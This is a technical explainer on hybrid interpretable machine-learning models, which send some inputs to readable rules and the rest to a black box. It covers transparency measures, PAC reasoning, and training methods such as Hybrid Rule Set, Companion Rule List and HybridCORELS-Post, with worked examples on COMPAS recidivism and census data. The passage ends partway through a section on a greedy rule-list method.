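# Hybrid interpretable models: routing inputs between simple rules and a black box, and the PAC argument for an optimal level of transparency

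## What is a hybrid interpretable model?

A hybrid interpretable model is a machine-learning predictor with two parts. One is a simple model that a person can read in full, such as a short list of if-then rules. The other is a black box, a model too large or complex for anyone to follow, such as a neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees. Each prediction comes from only one of them. Wang (2019) introduced the design in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* and compared it to a hospital, where a nurse or resident sees patients with textbook symptoms and senior doctors see the unusual cases.

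Most of the work since then concerns yes-or-no predictions from tables of data, in areas such as criminal justice, credit and medicine, where the people affected may want to know the reason for a prediction. Whoever builds a hybrid has to choose what share of the inputs the simple part should handle. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) argued from learning theory that the best share lies somewhere between none and all of them.

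### The two parts and the region

Ferry and colleagues write a hybrid model as a triplet ⟨h_c, h_s, Ω⟩. Here h_s is the interpretable part (s for simple), h_c is the black box (c for complex), and Ω is a region, meaning the set of inputs for which the interpretable part supplies the prediction. For an input x,

⟨h_c, h_s, Ω⟩(x) = h_s(x) if x lies in Ω, and h_c(x) otherwise.

One of their examples uses the records of 6,150 offenders from Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. The data set goes by the name COMPAS, after a proprietary risk-scoring tool in wide use in the US justice system. The task is to predict whether a person will re-offend within two years. In plain words, the hybrid runs as follows:

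1. No prior crimes, and aged 30 or over: predict no re-offence.
2. Otherwise, more than five prior crimes, and aged 24 to 30: predict re-offence.
3. Otherwise, one to three prior crimes, and aged 30 or over: predict no re-offence.
4. Otherwise: use the prediction of a random forest.

The first three lines form a rule list, an ordered series of rules in which the first match gives the answer. The random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, and the result has no short description. In this model, Ω is the set of people who match at least one of the three rules, h_s returns the label of the first matching rule, and h_c is the forest.

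Three invented cases show how the routing works. Maria is 45 and has two prior crimes. The first rule requires a clean record and the second requires more than five crimes, so neither applies to her. The third applies and predicts that she will not re-offend. Daniel is 27 and has seven prior crimes, so he matches the second rule, which predicts that he will re-offend. Kevin is 22 and has no record. He fails the first rule only because of his age and doesn't match the other two, so the forest makes his prediction. Maria and Daniel can each see which rule decided their prediction, but Kevin can't tell from the rules what the forest will predict for him.

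### The gate

The gate is the test that determines whether an input lies in Ω. In the COMPAS model, the rules themselves are the gate, so anyone can work out in advance whose predictions will come from the forest: everyone under 24, people between 24 and 30 with five or fewer prior crimes, and people over 30 with more than three.

The definition allows any region, though, and some gates are too complex for a person to read. Pisztora and Li (2023), in *Learning Performance Maximizing Ensembles with Explainability Guarantees*, train a simple model and a black box separately, then train a gate to allocate inputs between them. This lets them pair any simple model with any black box. However, the gate is a set of boosted trees or a neural network, so a person whose case goes to the simple model can read that model but can't see why their case went there instead of to the black box.

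Pisztora and Li criticize learning the gate and the simple model together, because the gate can take over the predicting until the simple model outputs one constant answer and explains nothing. Something like this happens in the COMPAS list, where everybody who matches the first rule gets the same label. It does little harm there because readers can see the conditions that sort people. The criticism is stronger when a hybrid's gate is opaque.

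### Transparency counts inputs

The transparency of a hybrid is the share of inputs that fall in Ω. For a whole population, it is the probability C = P(x ∈ Ω) that a randomly drawn input falls in Ω. Nobody knows that probability exactly, so researchers count how many inputs in a data set fall in Ω. For a data set S of n people, *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) defines transparency as |Ω ∩ S| / n. A pure black box has C = 0 and a fully interpretable model has C = 1. The deferral rate, 1 − C, is the share of inputs that go to the black box.

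The COMPAS hybrid has a transparency of 42.7% and an accuracy of 68.1% on test data. The rules cover about 525 of the roughly 1,230 test records, and the forest handles the other 705. Some papers call transparency "coverage" or "explainability level", and call the deferral rate "uncoverage".

The word "transparency" can mislead, because it doesn't measure how hard the interpretable part is to understand. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier hybrid whose supposedly readable part is a decision tree with 100 to 1,000 leaves. Such a tree could handle nearly every input and still be too complex for a person to understand. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that a readable format is not enough, since nobody can interpret a decision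 tree a hundred levels deep.

For this reason researchers measure simplicity separately. Wang counts the rules, while *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) counts the conditions inside them. The COMPAS list is very short, with three rules and six conditions, but its transparency is below one half.

### Why not explain the black box, or replace it?

There are two more obvious ways to deal with an unreadable model, and the case for hybrids rests on the weaknesses of both.

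One option is to keep the black box and fit a second model to explain it. Rudin (2018) points out in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* that such an explanation cannot match the black box everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and a reader can't tell which cases those are.

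An explainer can agree with a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin imagines a recidivism model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explainer could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. A judge would then read that the model predicts a defendant will be arrested because the defendant is black, even though the model doesn't use race. A hybrid avoids this problem inside Ω, because the rule there produces the prediction.

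The other way is to drop the black box and use a readable model for everyone. Rudin considers it a myth that this must reduce accuracy, which is the usual worry. Rudin argues that simple classifiers often do about as well as boosted trees or neural networks on structured data with meaningful features, and that belief in an inevitable trade-off stops researchers from looking for a good simple model. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results and repairing the data produced larger gains.

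Rudin also discusses Broward County, where CORELS, an algorithm that searches for a provably optimal rule list, produced three rules based on age, sex and prior offences, with a default prediction of "no arrest" for everyone else. Its true and false positive rates were similar to those of the COMPAS tool, which uses more than 130 factors. If three rules and a default are enough for the whole county, the running example may not need its random forest. The comparison was with a commercial score, not a well-tuned forest, but Rudin also cites work in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate at predicting recidivism.

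Wang and Lin accept that interpretable models sometimes match black boxes, and they study the cases where the black box is more accurate. They hypothesize that a black box with the best overall accuracy may not be the best on every part of the data, so a simple model can replace it on some part with little or no loss of accuracy.

Ferry and colleagues want to address the dispute by measurement. They would train hybrids at many levels of transparency, plot each one's accuracy against its transparency, and keep those that no other hybrid beats on both counts. This gives a curve from the black box at C = 0 to a fully interpretable model at C = 1. *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a single point on such a curve. Three rules classify 63% of the test cases in a set of mammograms, a neural network classifies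 the rest, and overall accuracy differs by less than 1% from that of the network alone.

The hybrid curve does address one of Rudin's complaints. Rudin had criticised a diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that showed accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to interpret, with no units on either axis and no data behind it. Transparency has a unit, but it is a different quantity from the one in the diagram, which ranked kinds of model by how readable they are. Rudin's claim is about the right-hand end of the hybrid curve, where C = 1. If accuracy is still level there, neither the black box nor the hybrid is necessary. If accuracy drops there, the cause may be the data or a poor method for finding rules, and the curve alone cannot show which.

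The positions have since moved closer. Heile and colleagues, with Rudin as a co-author, write that well-optimised single trees match black boxes mainly in noisy domains. They build a hybrid for the other domains, where a gap remains. Frost and colleagues caution that where regulators require an explanation for everybody, a model that provides explanations for only 63% of people may be unacceptable however accurate it is.

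### The reject option and learning to defer

The idea of passing hard cases to someone else predates hybrid models. In 1970, Chow analysed classification with a reject option, where a classifier may decline to predict. Declining carries a fixed penalty c, and a wrong prediction carries a penalty of 1. If the more likely label has probability p, predicting it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should decline whenever 1 − p is larger than c. With c = 0.2, it should decline for a person with a 70% chance of re-offending and predict for a person with a 90% chance. Chow's analysis assumed that these probabilities are fully known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they seldom are in real problems.

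In learning to defer, a model hands some cases to a human expert. Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes their contribution as building the expert's decisions into the cost function. The penalty for handing over a case then depends on how well the expert would do on it.

Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) observe in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* that learning when to defer to an expert is formally close to training a hybrid, if a black box replaces the expert. They note that the purpose differs, because research on deferral aims to reduce mistakes in uncertain situations. The test for deferring can also take any form, however opaque. The hybrids they study must have a readable gate as well as a readable model, which is stricter than the triplet definition requires. Frost and colleagues, whose gate has to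 be a short decision list, call this restriction a major challenge of their work.

The two purposes can lead to opposite treatment of the same person. Suppose the person's outcome is close to a coin toss and the forest predicts it no better than a rule does. A reject-option classifier with a low cost c would decline to predict. A hybrid would use the rule, since sending the case to the forest would make the prediction opaque without making it more accurate.

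### Error, overfitting and PAC guarantees

The argument for an optimal level of transparency uses a few terms from learning theory. A learning method receives a training sample, here M past records with known outcomes, and picks a model that fits them. The training error is the share of those records that the model gets wrong. The true error, which is what matters in use, is the probability that the model makes a wrong prediction on a new case from the same population. Researchers can't observe the true error directly, so they estimate it with the test error, which is the model's error on records set aside before training.

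A model overfits when it reproduces chance patterns in the training sample, so that its training error is low and its true error much higher. Rules can overfit, just as forests can. Wang and Lin warn that with no limit on the number of conditions, training will find long rules that are each correct on the very few cases they cover. For example, a rule with nine conditions that fits four people in the sample may be wrong about the next person it covers. The remedy is regularisation, which is any constraint or penalty that pushes learning towards simpler models and usually raises training error. Wang and Lin penalise every condition. Ferry and colleagues propose that sending inputs to a simple model can itself act as regularisation.

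How easily a method can overfit depends partly on its hypothesis class H, the set of functions it can produce. If H is finite, |H| is the number of functions in it. For the COMPAS data, Ferry and colleagues used a pool of 230 candidate conditions, counting a pair such as "no prior crimes and aged 30 or over" as one. An ordered list of three different conditions, each with a label of 0 or 1, can be built in 230 × 229 × 228 × 8 ways, or about 96 million. Some of those lists make identical predictions, so the number of distinct functions is smaller. Random forests can represent vastly more functions.

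PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Under a PAC guarantee, a model learned from enough training records has a true error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε is a chosen tolerable error and δ is a chosen small failure probability. The probability is over the draw of the training sample, so δ allows for the chance of drawing a very unrepresentative one. In the standard guarantees for finite classes, the number of records needed grows with the size of the class, |H|, because each additional function might fit the sample by chance. A PAC bound is an upper limit on the error, not an estimate of it. A method with a bound of 30% may have a true error of 5%, and another with a bound of 40% may have an even lower true error.

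## How are rules fitted around a black box that is already trained?

The first methods for training hybrids start from a finished black box. For example, a bank or hospital takes a trained random forest and searches for rules that can replace it on part of the data. Ferry and colleagues call this order Post-Black-Box training, and every earlier method they reviewed follows it. This order is practical because anyone with an accurate model can add rules without retraining it.

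### The objective

To compare one set of rules with another, a search needs a single number for each. Ferry and colleagues use

training error + λ × number of rules + β × share of inputs left to the black box,

and training looks for the rules with the lowest total. The training error is that of the whole hybrid, so it includes mistakes by the rules on the inputs they cover and mistakes by the black box on the rest. The λ term is a fixed penalty for each rule, which keeps the rules few enough to read. The β term penalises the deferral rate. If β is zero, transparency has no value in itself, and if β is very large, the rules take over every input. Whoever trains the hybrid chooses both numbers.

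Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs, λ is 0.001 and β is 0.05. A candidate rule would take over 100 inputs that now go to the black box. The black box gets 12 of them wrong and the rule would get 15 wrong. Adding the rule has three effects on the objective:

- The training error rises by 3/1,000, or 0.003.
- The penalty for rules rises by 0.001.
- The share left to the black box falls by 0.1, which lowers its penalty by 0.005.

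The total falls by 0.001, so the rule is worth adding even though it is slightly less accurate than the black box. In general, a rule that takes n of the M training inputs away from the black box lowers the objective when

(rule's errors − black box's errors on those n inputs) < βn − λM.

Here the right-hand side is 5 − 1 = 4, so the rule may make up to three more errors than the black box. With β = 0 the right-hand side is −1, and the rule would have to make at least two fewer errors. Raising λ to 0.01 and keeping β at 0.05 gives −5, so the rule would have to make at least six fewer. Inputs that an earlier rule covers don't count towards n, so a rule that looks good alone may add nothing to an existing set.

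### Why the black box's predictions are enough

The calculation uses each training input's features, its true outcome and the black box's prediction for it. It doesn't use the black box's code, its parameters or its model type, such as forest or neural network. Because the black box doesn't change while the rules are in training, its predictions can be treated as another column in the data table. *Hybrid Predictive Models* (Wang and Lin, 2021) points out that the owner of a proprietary model can therefore supply its predictions without disclosing how it works. The paper adds that the column could hold a person's past decisions, in which case the rules would take over part of that person's work.

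Hybrid training can correct the black box's mistakes because it compares the rules with the true outcomes, whereas an explainer imitates the black box, including its mistakes. If a random forest wrongly predicts re-offence for most of a group and a rule predicts the group correctly, moving the group to the rule lowers the training error. A hybrid can therefore be more accurate than its own black box.

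The two aims are easy to confuse. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the rules of Companion Rule List, one of the methods below, as surrogates that approximate a black box. But the method's objective counts agreement with the true labels, and its inventors, Pan, Wang and Hara, state in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) that it is not an explainer.

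These methods usually measure the black box's errors on the same records used to train it, as Ferry and colleagues do when they fit their rules. If the forest overfits, its errors on those records understate its errors on new cases. Suppose the forest in the example got 2 of the 100 inputs wrong in training but would get 12 in 100 wrong on new cases. A rule with 15 errors would then look 13 errors worse instead of three, and the search would reject it. Fitting the rules on records that were not used to train the black box would remove this bias, but it would leave fewer records for training it.

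### Hybrid Rule Set

Wang's method, Hybrid Rule Set, learns a set of positive rules and a set of negative rules. An input that satisfies any positive rule gets the positive label. If it satisfies none of them but does satisfy a negative rule, it gets the negative label. All other inputs go to the black box. One of Wang's models predicts heart disease:

1. Under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178, or serum cholesterol of at least 234 with an abnormal thallium scan and at least one marked vessel: predict heart disease.
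2. Otherwise, over 40 with any chest pain type except type 4: predict no heart disease.
3. Otherwise: use the black box's prediction.

Some patients satisfy both a positive and a negative rule. A 50-year-old with type 2 chest pain, cholesterol of 250, an abnormal scan and one marked vessel fits both the second positive rule and the negative rule. The model predicts heart disease because the positive rules come first.

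Wang's objective subtracts β times the transparency, while Ferry and colleagues' adds β times the deferral rate. The two objectives differ only by the constant β, so the same rules minimise both.

Finding those rules is hard because there are so many combinations. Wang first uses FP-Growth, a standard algorithm that lists the combinations of conditions that many records share, to produce candidate rules. Even 300 candidates can form about 10^90 different sets. Wang therefore uses simulated annealing, a random local search that moves from one set of rules to a similar one. It starts with no rules at all, which is the pure black box, and at each step it tries one of these moves with about equal probability:

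- remove a rule, to make the model simpler;
- add a rule, to make it more transparent;
- draw a training input that the hybrid gets wrong, and add or remove a rule to put it right.

If the black box misclassifies an input, the algorithm adds a rule that covers the input and assigns the correct label. If a positive rule caused the mistake, the algorithm removes that rule. If a negative rule caused it, the algorithm either removes the rule or adds a positive one, which takes precedence. It sometimes picks the most precise rule available and sometimes a random one.

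The algorithm keeps any change to the rule set that lowers the objective. It also keeps some changes that raise the objective, because otherwise it could stop at a set that no single change improves, even if a very different set is better. The chance of keeping a change that raises the objective shrinks as the search goes on. At the end, the algorithm returns the best set it found.

Wang also derives bounds that narrow the search. Let J be the lowest total found so far. Each rule adds λ to the total, so the best set has at most J/λ rules. A hybrid with at least one rule has a total of at least λ + β(1 − C), so if the best hybrid has any rules, its transparency must be at least 1 − (J − λ)/β. Both limits tighten as J falls. Take λ = 0.01 and β = 0.5, and suppose the best hybrid so far has a training error of 0.10, two rules and a transparency of 0.80. Then J is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.22, and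 the search can rule out any hybrid with more than 22 rules, or with at least one rule and a transparency below 0.58. The algorithm removes a rule when the current set has too many and adds one when its transparency is too low.

Another bound discards narrow rules before the search starts. A positive rule must cover at least λM training inputs, and a negative rule at least λM/(1 − β). The reasoning is that deleting a rule saves λ and adds at most one error for each input the rule covered. But deleting a rule can also reduce transparency, which is penalized too. For positive rules, the proof in Wang and Lin's 2019 preprint assumes that transparency stays the same. Accounting for the lost transparency lowers the threshold to λM/(1 + β) for both kinds of rule.

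With 1,000 training inputs and the same λ and β, the published thresholds are 10 inputs for positive rules and 20 for negative ones, while the corrected threshold is about 7. A negative rule might cover 15 inputs and get all of them right where the black box gets all of them wrong. Adding it would lower the objective by 0.015 + 0.0075 − 0.01 = 0.0125, but pruning at the published threshold discards it. The pruning can therefore remove a rule that belongs in the best model, which contradicts the theorem. As β approaches 1, the published threshold for negative rules grows without limit. The risk of overfitting is still a reason to drop narrow rules.

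### Linear scores with two cut-offs

Searching for rules takes time. In the preprint's tests on four data sets, average training times ranged from 2 to 42 minutes for Hybrid Rule Set and from 26 seconds to two and a half minutes for the linear hybrid that Wang and Lin propose as an alternative.

The linear part of the hybrid gives each input a score, w·x, which is a weighted sum of the input's features. The hybrid predicts the positive label for scores at or above an upper cut-off, θ+, and the negative label for scores at or below a lower cut-off, θ−. It uses the black box for scores in between. One such model predicts whether a person in US census data earns more than $50,000 a year, with cut-offs of 1.98 and 0.70. More years of education raise the score, and never having married lowers it. The model predicts "more than $50,000" for someone with a score of 2.3 and "$50,000 or less" for someone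 with a score of 0.4. It sends someone with a score of 1.2 to the black box, an AdaBoost ensemble. The linear part handles 39% of people.

The objective again has terms for errors, complexity and transparency. A penalty on the weights pushes many of them to zero, so the score uses fewer features. A penalty on the gap θ+ − θ− is a proxy for the penalty on the deferral rate. Narrowing the gap sends fewer inputs to the black box, although how many fewer depends on how many scores lie inside the gap.

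The error term needs a customised formula because the hybrid has two cut-offs, while an ordinary linear classifier has one. Wang and Lin observe that only one cut-off matters for each training input, and the black box's prediction determines which. If the black box predicts positive, the hybrid predicts positive for every score above θ−. If the black box predicts negative, the hybrid predicts positive only for scores of at least θ+. In the census model, when AdaBoost classifies a high earner correctly, the hybrid does too at any score above 0.70. When AdaBoost misclassifies a high earner, the score must be at least 1.98 for the linear part to correct the mistake.

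Training penalises each input according to where its score lies relative to that input's cut-off. If the black box outputs a probability instead of a label, the penalty uses both cut-offs, weighted by the predicted probabilities of the two labels. For example, if the positive label has a predicted probability of 0.8, θ− gets a weight of 0.8 and θ+ a weight of 0.2.

With a suitable penalty, the whole objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. A standard gradient method can then approach the best solution without the random moves that rules require. That solution is best only for the substitute penalties, so it may not have the fewest actual errors for its level of transparency. The linear hybrids trained faster than the rule sets, but they were longer to read because they tended to use more features than the rule sets used conditions.

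*Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors* (Rafique, Wang and Lin, 2019) extends the idea to more than two labels. Each label has its own linear score and margin. The hybrid predicts a label if that label's score beats every other score by at least the label's margin, and otherwise it uses the black box. One of the paper's data sets records whether drivers decline a coupon, use it right away or use it later. Suppose the margin for "decline" is 1.0. If the scores for these three outcomes are 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, "decline" leads by 1.2 and the hybrid predicts it. If the score for "decline" is only 1.7, the lead is 0.8 and the black box makes the prediction.

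Training is again a convex problem, with a penalty on the sum of the margins. It treats an input differently depending on whether the black box classifies it correctly. If the black box is right, the hybrid is also right unless a wrong label wins by its margin. If the black box is wrong, the hybrid is right only if the correct label wins by its margin.

### Companion Rule List

With all these methods, getting a different level of transparency means changing a setting and training again. Companion Rule List instead produces a series of hybrids in one run. Its rules form an ordered list, so a user can stop after any rule and send the remaining inputs to the black box.

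Pan and colleagues show a four-rule list that predicts delinquency from a survey of young people. Its second rule, for example, predicts delinquency for boys who have tried smoking. That rule is right for 66.0% of the people it covers, against 69.7% for the black box. It covers 6.6% of the data, so using it costs about 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy. The same calculation for each rule gives these options:

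| Rules in use | Transparency | Accuracy lost relative to the black box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | none |
| 1 | 83.7% | none |
| 2 | 90.3% | 0.2 points |
| 3 | 97.1% | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 99.7% | 1.1 points |

Pan and colleagues want the user to make this choice for each prediction, after seeing the rule and the estimated accuracy of both options. They surveyed 154 people, mostly computer science and business students, about how they would choose. About 80% tolerated a rule that was up to 4% less accurate than the black box, in relative terms. Roughly another 20% rejected the rule at a loss of 5%, but at least 30% still preferred it at a loss of 25%. This variation is a reason not to fix one level of transparency for everyone, although the participants were judging survey examples and had no stake in the outcome.

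Since the method has to serve every preference, its objective has no β. Pan and colleagues plot accuracy against transparency and maximise the area under the curve, minus a penalty for each rule. If A_m is the hybrid's accuracy with the first m of M rules in use and T_m is its transparency, the area is

½ × Σ (A_m + A_{m−1}) × (T_m − T_{m−1}), summed over m = 1 to M.

This is the area under straight lines that join the available options. It gives equal weight to every level of transparency from 0 to 1. In the delinquency example, accuracy stays level up to 83.7% transparency and then drops, so the area is only 0.0006 smaller than if the rules had lost no accuracy. The last three rules matter most to a user who needs nearly full transparency, but they hardly affect the area, which is what training maximises.

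The search is another form of simulated annealing. It starts with three rules and repeatedly adds a rule, removes one, swaps two or replaces one. Pan and colleagues compared the results with rule lists from CORELS and Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists, two algorithms that don't use the black box in training. With a random forest as the black box, Companion Rule List had the largest area on seven of eight data sets, by 0.004 to 0.011 over the next best method. Pan and colleagues attribute this to its use of the black box's predictions. But it also optimised the area directly, which the other two did not, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

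### Rules for the cases where the black box is unsure

The linear hybrids classify inputs with clear-cut scores and send those with scores in the middle to the black box. The more recent *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (Wielinga and Heyninck, 2025) instead keeps the black box's confident predictions and uses rules for the rest. The rules come from FOLD-R++, an algorithm that learns default rules with exceptions, such as "predict this label under these conditions, unless one of these exceptions holds".

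If the black box's confidence in its prediction is above 0.6, the hybrid model uses that prediction. Otherwise, it uses the rules. With two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the rules handle only inputs where the confidence is between 0.5 and 0.6. This design needs the black box to provide confidence scores as well as predictions. A person also can't tell from the rules alone whether they will apply to an input, because that depends on the black box's output.

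The algorithm learns the rules from the training data without using the black box, so training never checks whether they do better on the uncertain cases. Results on five medical data sets were mixed. On heart disease, the rules raised the accuracy of a support vector machine (a classifier that separates the labels with a boundary) from 63.5% to 71.3%, but the rules alone reached 74.3%. On autism screening, the rules lowered a random forest's accuracy from 97.4% to 96.1%.

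### Why the same settings give different transparency

Methods that search for rules at random give the user little control over the hybrid's transparency. Ferry and colleagues trained Hybrid Rule Set repeatedly on two data sets, with 20 values of β spanning four orders of magnitude. Reruns with the same β but a different random seed produced hybrids with different transparencies, so a higher β did not reliably give a more transparent model. On Adult, a version of the census income data, transparency jumped from 0 to about 0.5 when β was near 0.01.

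A jump like this can happen even with a perfect search, because β sets the weight of coverage in the objective but doesn't fix its level. Suppose one rule covers half the data, adds 0.004 to the training error and has a penalty of λ = 0.001. Adding it lowers the objective when 0.5β exceeds 0.005, so when β exceeds 0.01. As β passes that value, the best hybrid may go from having no rules to sending half the inputs to one.

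Some levels of transparency may not be reachable at any value of β. Suppose another rule covers 25% of the data and adds 0.003 to the error, with the same λ. It beats the pure black box only if β is above 0.016, but at those values the rule that covers half the data has a lower total. A user who wanted 25% transparency would never get the narrower rule from this objective, even though it is the more accurate of the two.

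Companion Rule List offers several levels of transparency per run, but because its search is random, those levels change from run to run. Ferry and colleagues trained it with ten random seeds on COMPAS and on Adult. On half the COMPAS runs, a user who wanted a transparency of at least 0.5 would have had to accept about 0.75. On half the Adult runs, a user who wanted at least 0.25 would have had to accept 0.5. The extra transparency may reduce accuracy.

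Part of the reason is that many different lists have almost the same area. Under Pan and colleagues' settings, the search keeps a change that reduces its objective by 0.0001 about 90% of the time at the first step and still about 21% of the time at the last of its 50,000 steps. Two runs can therefore end with lists that score almost equally well but cover very different shares of the data. Ferry and colleagues respond by replacing the random search with an exact one and making the minimum transparency a hard constraint.

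## How can the transparency level be set in advance?

Suppose a hospital requires that at least 70% of its patients get their prediction from a readable rule. Its analysts can make this a constraint on training by considering only hybrids with a deferral rate of at most t, here 30%, and picking the one with the lowest error.

### What a penalty can miss

A constraint can also reach the hybrids that a penalty misses at every value of β. Any hybrid that minimises the penalised objective is the most accurate one possible at its own deferral rate. The reverse is false, as Schwartz and colleagues show with a data set of seven records. Each record has two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, and its label is 1 when the features are equal:

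| x₁ | x₂ | Label | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The interpretable part is a decision tree with a single split. Each of its two branches either predicts one label or defers to a black box, which makes no errors here. If the split is on x₁, the branch x₁ = 0 holds three records, and predicting 0 for them is wrong once. The branch x₁ = 1 holds four records, two of each label, so either prediction is wrong twice. A split on x₂ gives the same numbers. That leaves four hybrids worth considering:

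| Hybrid | Records deferred | Errors | Errors + β × records deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Defer when x₁ = 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 3β |
| Defer when x₁ = 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 + 4β |
| Always defer | 7 | 0 | 7β |

Someone who can accept three deferrals out of seven should get the hybrid that defers when x₁ = 0. But its total is lower than that of the hybrid that never defers only if β is less than 1/3, and lower than that of the hybrid that defers when x₁ = 1 only if β is more than 1. No value of β meets both conditions. As β falls, the hybrid with the lowest total changes from one that never defers to one that defers four times at β = 1/2, and then to one that defers all seven times at β = 1/3. Under a limit of three deferrals, choosing by lowest total can therefore give only the hybrid that never defers. It makes three errors instead of two, which lowers accuracy by 14 percentage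 points.

On a graph of errors against deferrals, a penalty finds only the points that a straight line can touch from below. At three deferrals, the line from (0, 3) to (4, 1) is at 1.5 errors. The missed hybrid makes two errors with three deferrals, so it lies above the line.

Schwartz and colleagues extend the example to larger data sets on which the loss approaches 25 points. These are extreme cases, though. They found the seven records by searching every data set of that size for the largest loss, and on many random data sets the loss was much smaller or zero.

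Transparency can also jump with trees, as it did with Hybrid Rule Set on Adult. When Schwartz and colleagues trained trees to recognise forged banknotes with 20 values of β, asking for at least 25%, 50% or 75% transparency always led to a hybrid with 79.4% transparency on test data.

### An exact search with a minimum transparency

Ferry and colleagues build the constraint into HybridCORELS-Post, which fits a rule list to work with an already trained black box. The method adapts CORELS, an algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists. A CORELS list consists of a prefix of rules followed by a default label for inputs that match none of them. HybridCORELS-Post learns only the prefix and sends unmatched inputs to the black box instead of giving them a default label.

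CORELS arranges all possible prefixes in a tree. The root is the empty prefix, and each child adds one rule to the end of its parent. Each new rule gets the label that is right for most of the records it newly matches, so the search doesn't need to try both labels. Even so, the 230 candidate conditions for COMPAS can form about 139 trillion prefixes of six rules, so the search has to discard most of them without evaluating them.

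It does this with a lower bound, a total that no extension of a given prefix can beat:

(errors on matched records + unavoidable errors on the rest) / M + λ × (number of rules + 1).

The matched records are included because later rules can't change their predictions. Unavoidable errors come from records that have identical features but different labels. If five people have the same features and three of them re-offended, every model gets at least two of the five wrong. The last term is there because any extension has at least one more rule.

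For example, suppose there are 1,000 training records and λ = 0.01. A prefix of two rules matches 400 records and gets 60 of them wrong, and the other 600 include 25 unavoidable errors. The bound is 85/1,000 + 0.03 = 0.115. If the search has already found a total of 0.11, it can discard every longer list that starts with these two rules.

The search for a hybrid then runs as follows:

1. Start with a single rule that gives everyone the majority label. Its transparency is 100%, so it meets any minimum.
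2. Take a prefix from the queue, which at first holds only the empty prefix.
3. Calculate the hybrid's total. If it is lower than the best so far and the prefix matches enough records, store it as the new best.
4. Calculate the lower bound. If it is below the best total, put all one-rule extensions of the prefix in the queue.
5. Repeat until the queue is empty.

The pseudo-code that Ferry and colleagues published applies the bound before step 3, so it can discard a prefix that gives a better hybrid than the best so far. This can happen because the bound includes the penalty for an extra rule, which can make it higher than the prefix's own total. Suppose the black box makes only 30 errors on the 600 unmatched records. The total is then 90/1,000 + 0.02 = 0.11. If the best total so far were 0.112, the pseudo-code would discard this prefix because its bound is 0.115. Evaluating each prefix before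 applying the bound, as above, avoids the problem.

#### Why the bound still works with a black box

The bound doesn't need to change when a black box replaces a default label on the unmatched records, even though the black box usually makes fewer errors, because it is already based on the best case for those records. Suppose the black box gets 70 of the 600 wrong. Later rules might correct up to 45 of these errors, but 25 will remain whichever part of the hybrid makes the predictions.

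This argument requires the black box and the rules to use the same features. If a forest used exact ages and the rules used only age bands, the forest could distinguish two people whom the rules could not. It could then avoid some of the errors counted as unavoidable, so the bound would be too high and the search could discard the best hybrid.

Another shortcut carries over from CORELS. Two prefixes with the same rules in different orders match the same people, so they leave the same remaining people to the black box. The search can keep the more accurate order and drop the other.

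#### The constraint and the certificate

The minimum transparency appears only in step 3. The search can't discard a prefix for matching too few records, because adding rules may bring it up to the minimum. The constraint makes the search harder because, with fewer eligible hybrids, the best total tends to stay higher and the bound rules out fewer prefixes.

Ferry and colleagues also keep a tiny penalty, β, on deferral so that the search picks the more transparent of two hybrids with equal errors and equally many rules. They set β to the smaller of 1/(2M) and λ/2. With 1,000 records and λ = 0.01, β is 0.0005. Moving every record from the black box to the rules would then lower the total by 0.0005, less than the 0.001 that one extra error adds.

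If the queue empties, the result has a certificate of optimality, meaning that no other prefix from the same candidate rules has a lower total on the training data, given this black box, this λ and this minimum transparency. A different black box or rules from outside the candidate pool might still give a better hybrid, and the optimal prefix can still overfit the training data.

The candidate pool is probably the most serious of these limits. Ferry and colleagues used conditions on one or two features that at least 1% of records met, added their negations, and kept up to 300 candidates, choosing those that matched the most records. The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features give 800 possible rules with one or two conditions, and 200 features give 80,000. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* accordingly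 describes CORELS as handling hundreds of thousands of records, but only in problems with few features.

The search may also run out of time or memory, since Ferry and colleagues limited each run to one hour of processor time and 8 GB of memory. A run that reaches either limit returns the best prefix it has found, which still has the required transparency but no certificate. Certifying the rules and the black box together would require a method that trains both at once, which they leave as an open problem.

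### A greedy list with guarantees

Frost and colleagues give up exact optimality for a much faster method. Their algorithm adds one rule at a time and never revisits a choice. At each step it looks only at the training records that no earlier rule covers. Among the rules that match enough of these records to make up at least a share ℓ of all training data, it picks the one with the lowest error rate. It stops once the list covers a share s of the training data, and the black box handles any input the rules don't cover.

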